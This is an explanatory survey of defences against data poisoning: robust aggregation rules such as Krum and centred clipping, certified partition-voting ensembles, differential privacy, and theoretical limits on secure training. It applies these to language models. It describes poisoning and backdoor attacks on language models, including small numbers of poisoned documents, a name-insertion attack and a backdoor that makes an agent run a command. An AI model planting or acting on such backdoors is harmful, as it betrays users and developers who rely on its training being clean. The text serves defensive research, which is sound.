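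Krum guarantees that the update it selects points, on average, less than 90 degrees away from the true gradient. This requires n > 2f + 2, where n is the number of participants and f is the number of attackers, and a true gradient that is long compared with the differences between honest participants' updates. With 20 participants and 4 attackers, the gradient must be about 9.5 times as long as one honest participant's typical error in estimating it. Larger batches reduce that error, but the gradient shrinks as training nears its end. The server also has to compare every pair of updates, so doubling the number of participants roughly quadruples the work.

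No rule can always recover the average of the honest participants' numbers. Suppose 90 participants send −1 and 10 send +1, and the server is told that 10 of the 100 are attackers. If the attackers are the ten who sent +1, the honest average is −1. If they are among those who sent −1, it is about −0.78. The server receives the same numbers in both cases. If it answers −1 and the honest average is −0.78, its squared error is one-eighth of the variance among the honest participants' numbers.

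Bareilles, Bouaziz and colleagues (2026) report in *Byzantine Machine Learning* that, with f attackers among n participants, every robust rule has a worst-case squared error of at least f/(n − 2f) times the variance among honest updates. They also published the first proof that MultiKrum, a popular variant of Krum that averages several low-scoring updates, is robust. With 10 attackers among 100 participants, their formulas put the worst-case factor between 0.5 and 2.6 for MultiKrum at its best setting, and between 1.2 and 6.6 for Krum. Averaging more of the honest updates therefore improves the guarantee, but the error still grows with the differences between honest participants.

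### When honest participants differ

Robust rules can do harm even when nobody is attacking. If half the participants send +1 and the other half −1, the true average is 0, but Krum has to return one of the two values, and one extra participant on either side moves the median to that side's value. *Byzantine-Robust Learning on Heterogeneous Datasets via Bucketing* (Karimireddy, He and Jaggi, 2020) measured the effect on handwritten digits. The first test had 20 honest participants and data in which some digits were much rarer than others. The second used balanced data, but 5 of its 25 participants were attackers who copied one honest participant's updates. The table gives accuracy on test images.

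| Rule | No attack, similar data | No attack, different data | Copying attack, different data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain average | 98.8% | 98.8% | 92.7% |
| Krum | 98.0% | 89.9% | 37.3% |
| Median of each parameter | 97.7% | 80.4% | 64.3% |
| Geometric median | 98.6% | 82.6% | 78.9% |
| Centred clipping | 98.8% | 98.8% | 91.5% |

When participants held different data, the Krum and median models mostly learned the two or three most common digits, even without an attack. A spam filter trained this way might similarly fail to learn from the Portuguese office's mail, because few other offices send anything like it. The copying attack is hard to filter out because every update the attackers send is a copy of one from an honest participant.

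Centred clipping kept its accuracy much better. It starts from a guess at the average and limits how far each update can pull the result from that guess, so unusual participants still count. Karimireddy and colleagues also proposed bucketing, in which the server averages random groups of updates before applying a robust rule. The group averages vary less than single updates do, but one attacker can spoil a whole group. With groups of two, 10 attackers among 100 participants can spoil 10 of the 50 groups, which doubles the share of bad inputs.

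### Splitting the data and taking a vote

*Deep Partition Aggregation* (Levine and Feizi, 2020) introduced a certified defence that works with ordinary neural networks. The developer splits the training set into separate parts, trains a model on each, and has the models vote on every input. A hash function assigns each example to a part based only on that example's content, so adding an example does not move the others, and a poisoned example can influence only one model.

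Suppose 100 models vote 70 to 30 that a message is legitimate. Each added poisoned example can change at most one vote, so the result is guaranteed to survive 19 of them, which would leave the vote at 51 to 49 in the worst case. Twenty could produce a tie. Altering an existing example counts as removing one and adding another, which may affect two models, so the guarantee covers only nine altered examples.

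The certificate applies to one input at a time, and a 52 to 48 vote withstands only one added example. It holds even if the original data isn't clean or the poison looks ordinary. Wang and Feizi (2023) point out in *On Practical Aspects of Aggregation Defenses against Data Poisoning Attacks* that it also covers backdoors, as long as the trigger would not change the vote if the training data were unpoisoned.

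The table shows Levine and Feizi's results. The last column gives how many training images can be added or removed while the method still guarantees a correct answer for half of the test images.

| Dataset | Training images | Parts | Accuracy without attack | Changes withstood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 1,200 | 95.9% | 448 |
| Handwritten digits (MNIST) | 60,000 | 3,000 | 93.4% | 509 |
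| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 50 | 70.2% | 9 |
| Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | 50,000 | 250 | 55.7% | 5 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 50 | 89.2% | 20 |
| German traffic signs (GTSRB) | 39,209 | 100 | 55.9% | 4 |

Splitting the training data into more parts allows a larger winning margin, but leaves each model less data to learn from. This did little harm on digits. On photographs, going from 50 parts to 250 made the models so inaccurate that the guarantee got worse as well. Even with 50 parts, the guarantee for photographs covers only nine images in 50,000, or 0.018%.

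Much stronger guarantees are possible if the attacker can change only labels. Every model can then learn to recognise visual features from the full set of unlabelled images, and needs the labels in its own part only for the last step. With 1,000 parts, this version withstood 392 wrong labels on CIFAR-10 and kept an accuracy of 89%.

Later work improved the guarantees moderately. *Improved Certified Defenses against Data Poisoning with (Deterministic) Finite Aggregation* (2022) uses each example to train several models in a structured way. *Run-Off Election* (2023) adds a second vote between the two leading answers, which raised certified accuracy by up to about 4.8% on the digits and 4.7% on the photographs. *Exact Certification of Neural Networks and Partition Aggregation Ensembles against Label Poisoning* (2026) analyzes the models' internals to calculate how much wrong labels could actually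 change their votes. *Certifying Graph Neural Networks Against Label and Structure Poisoning* (2026) extends voting to networks of linked records.

There may be little room to improve on voting. *Lethal Dose Conjecture on Data Poisoning* (2022) proposes a general limit on how much poisoned data any method can tolerate. If the conjecture is right, voting is already within a constant factor of the best possible defence, provided the models that vote need as little data as possible to learn the task.

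### The cost of voting for language models

Training many models need not take more computing than training one. Wang and Feizi split a reduced-size version of ImageNet into 16 parts and made each network a quarter as wide. Training all 16 took 2.9 hours, compared with 5.3 hours for one full-width network. Classifying 50,000 images took longer, 78 seconds instead of 14, because every model has to process every input.

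The loss of data is a bigger obstacle when pretraining a language model. A developer would need at least 501 models, all giving the same answer, to guarantee that 250 added documents couldn't change it. Splitting the 15 trillion tokens used for Llama 3 among them would leave each with about 30 billion, less than a third of what Zhang and colleagues used to train models of at most 7 billion parameters. The developer would also have to run all 501 models for every answer.

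Voting is also harder with text because two models may give the same advice in different words, and changing one token affects everything after it. Ghitu and Wicker (2026), in *Towards Poisoning Robustness Certification for Natural Language Generation*, adapted voting to text for the fine-tuning stage, where the datasets are much smaller. They certify either that poison cannot change the output at all or, less strictly, that it cannot produce a particular harmful output.

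The largest test used 50,000 examples of an assistant choosing software tools, divided into 500 parts, with a copy of a one-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on each part. For the median test request, an attacker would have had to poison at least 249 examples, about 0.5% of the set, to make the system choose a different valid tool. The system chose the right tool 67% of the time, compared with 40% for the model before fine-tuning. An answer took 150 seconds on a single graphics processor instead of 0.3 seconds, but running enough processors in parallel could remove most of the delay.

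The guarantee was much weaker for open-ended replies. Ghitu and Wicker split a set of human preferences into 20 parts and trained three small models on it. For one of the models, ordinary voting was guaranteed to protect an average of six tokens at the start of a reply from a single poisoned example, and half a token from nine. The guarantee against one particular harmful reply lasted longer, about 21 tokens with one poisoned example and 9 tokens with nine.

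The same 20-way vote did far better against a real attack than these figures suggest. When the team poisoned 10% of the preference data to work a chosen name into the model's answers, the attack's highest success rate fell from 48.9% for a single model to 5.7% for the vote. The defence can therefore still help beyond its certified limit, though a low success rate for one attack doesn't guarantee protection against others. The certificates also cover only the fine-tuning data, so a backdoor from pretraining would be present in every copy of the model.

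### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one person's data can change a trained model. For any set of possible models, the chance that training ends in that set when it includes the person's data may be at most

e^ε × (the chance without that data) + δ

where smaller values of ε and δ give stronger protection. Developers usually achieve this by clipping each example's gradient and adding random noise at every training step. The aim is to protect private records, but the same limit applies to someone who contributes poison. *On the Effectiveness of Mitigating Data Poisoning Attacks with Gradient Shaping* (2020) gives a practical reason to expect some benefit, which is that poisoned gradients tend to differ from clean ones in size and direction.

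The protection weakens quickly as the number of poisoned records rises. If the guarantee covers single records, and δ is left out, k poisoned records can multiply the chance of a bad outcome by at most e^(kε). With ε at 0.1, the maximum factor is 2.7 for ten records but about 70 billion for 250, which is too large to be a useful limit. Companies have also used much larger values of ε. *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* (El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues, 2022) cites a value of 14 in Apple's iOS 10, which permits a factor of 1.2 million for a single contribution.

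Lower values require more noise, and the noise costs accuracy. El-Mhamdi and colleagues adapt a proof that any private estimate of an average must, in the worst case, have a squared error of at least roughly

d × Δ² / N²

where N is the number of people, d the number of parameters and Δ the maximum length of one person's gradient. They expect Δ² to grow in proportion to d, which makes the error about d²/N², and conclude that accuracy requires far more people than parameters. The largest models have more parameters than there are people on Earth.

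Two recent papers give reasons to be cautious about relying on differential privacy. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (2026) lists it among the ways to reduce poisoning but calls preventing poisoning in large language model pipelines an open challenge. *Loss Landscape Poisoning* (2026) describes a poisoning attack that makes a model memorise other people's private records, and reports that the attack still works at noise levels that keep the model useful. The paper says this is because differential privacy bounds one record's effect on the parameters but not the shape of the loss around them.

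### The argument that accuracy and security conflict

El-Mhamdi and colleagues argue that no very large model can be both highly accurate and secure against poisoning. They point out that a billion people writing 300 words a day produce about 10¹⁵ words in ten years, a hundred times as many as all the world's books contain, so developers who want accuracy use text that nobody has verified. The people who write this text differ greatly, and would complete a sentence about the greatest tennis player of all time with different names. The most accurate models also memorise much of their training data, which requires very many parameters.

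Gradient descent trains a model by repeatedly averaging gradients from different people's data. Finding an average is itself a training problem, because the average of a set of points is the point with the smallest total squared distance to them. A method that could train securely on every problem could therefore estimate averages securely, and any limit on secure averaging applies to that method too.

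Such a limit follows from the kind of ambiguity described above, with 90 participants sending −1 and 10 sending +1. If f of N people are malicious and honest gradients can have any length up to Δ, every rule has a worst-case error of at least

f × Δ / (N − f)

If one person in a thousand is malicious, the model has d = 1 trillion parameters, and Δ is the square root of d, then the squared error is about a million.

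Most attackers can supply false data but not false gradients. Earlier work had proved that poisoned data can do as much harm as false gradients in linear and logistic regression. Bouaziz, El-Mhamdi and Usunier (2024), in *Inverting Gradient Attacks Makes Powerful Data Poisoning*, extended this to neural networks by experiment. They constructed images whose gradients imitated a gradient attack, and reduced a classifier to random guessing with as little as 1% poisoned data. But their attacker could see the model's parameters and design new poison at every training step, which somebody posting text on the web cannot do.

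The argument rules out a method that is secure for every training problem, but not one that is secure for language, which is what a language model's developer needs. The figure of a million also sounds worse than it is, because it adds up errors over a trillion parameters. The error is only 0.1% of Δ, the same as the attackers' share of the people. The bound for differential privacy likewise shrinks when measured against Δ.

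An error of 0.1% of Δ is trivial if honest people's gradients mostly point the same way. But if those gradients mostly cancel, their average may be smaller than the error, and the attackers could decide the direction of the step.

### Why more parameters can help the attacker

Hoang proved in 2024 that honest gradients can agree so little that robust rules stop protecting the model. The theorem concerns linear and logistic regression, with a developer who replaces the average gradient with the geometric median or a clipped average. Let D be the number of parameters, H the number of honest examples and P the number of poisoned ones. If

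D ≥ 169H²/P²

then for almost any set of honest data, and any model the attacker wants, some set of poisoned examples makes training stop at that model if it gets there. With one poisoned example per hundred honest ones, the threshold is 169 × 100², or about 1.7 million parameters.

The reason is that random directions in a space with many dimensions are almost at right angles to one another. In these models, each honest example pulls along a line set by its input. If the inputs have no preferred direction, only about 1/√D of a typical pull acts in the direction that would improve the model, where D is the number of parameters. Clipping limits each example's pull to one unit, so H honest examples together give about H/√D units of useful pull. An attacker can aim all P poisoned examples the same way and get P units. The proof needs a constant of 13, so the attacker can cancel the honest pull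 when P is at least 13H/√D, and squaring both sides gives the theorem. At 1.69 million parameters, √D is 1,300, so one poisoned example can cancel the pull of a hundred honest ones.

The theorem assumes that honest inputs are spread symmetrically in all directions and that the attacker fully controls the poisoned examples. Hoang estimates that an attacker who can only change the labels of existing examples does about √D times less harm. The theorem also requires H to be at least 6,272 × D × ln D, or about 150 billion honest examples for a model with 1.69 million parameters. Hoang outlines a version for smaller datasets in which P must be at least 728 × √(H × ln D). For a linear model with 13 billion parameters and 260 billion honest examples, this minimum is about 1.8 billion poisoned examples, or 0.7% of the data.

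Poisoned data can hold training at the attacker's model without being able to lead it there. For the geometric median, the poison can consist of ordinary inputs with the labels that the attacker's model would give them. These examples hold training in place once it reaches that model, but elsewhere they pull in scattered directions, as honest examples do, so training may never reach it. With clipping, poison that can hold training at the attacker's model also leads it there, because the clipped loss in these problems still has only one valley, and the point where the pulls cancel is at the bottom of it.

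Hoang's experiments suggest that poisoned data can do harm well below the threshold. Two poisoned examples among 5,000 honest ones badly damaged a linear regression that used a trimmed average, which discards the most extreme values for each parameter. Adding parameters first reduced the error and then increased it, and the best number of parameters fell as the amount of poison rose. The attacker in these tests sent false gradients at each step. For such models, this is equivalent to poisoning the data only if the attacker can keep changing the data.

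### How far the theorems apply to language models

Language does not meet the symmetry assumption, because sentences share grammar, vocabulary and facts, so many of them pull a model's parameters in common directions. Hoang offers only an informal argument for neural networks and expects the danger to start at larger sizes in them, but still suggests that models trained in highly adversarial settings should not exceed billions of parameters. Experiments on language models have not found such a threshold. Souly and colleagues' 250 poisoned documents worked about equally well on models from 600 million to 13 billion parameters.

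People's writing varies, as El-Mhamdi and colleagues point out, but a language model can represent disagreement by spreading its probability over several answers. Attackers who supply 0.1% of the completions of a common sentence therefore barely change those probabilities. Robust aggregation gives less protection on rare subjects or after a trigger the attackers invented, because there is little honest data to counter the poisoned data.

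The theorems are therefore an uncertain guide to what practical attackers can do. They overstate the risk that someone will take control of a whole language model, because such an attacker rarely knows the honest data or supplies 1% of it. They also give no reassurance about backdoors, which can work with far less poisoned data. But they do establish that for some kinds of data no robust rule can guarantee accuracy, so a developer who claims such a guarantee has to state what they assume about the honest data.

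Most developers already use a cheaper defence, further training on data they trust. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) reports that continued training on clean data worked quite well in some tests but does not protect against every attack. For example, post-training on clean data removed Zhang and colleagues' backdoor for harmful requests, but not the one that made Hu and colleagues' agent run a command. El-Mhamdi and colleagues object that fine-tuning offers no guarantee, because a model may behave well on most prompts but badly on one that nobody tried.
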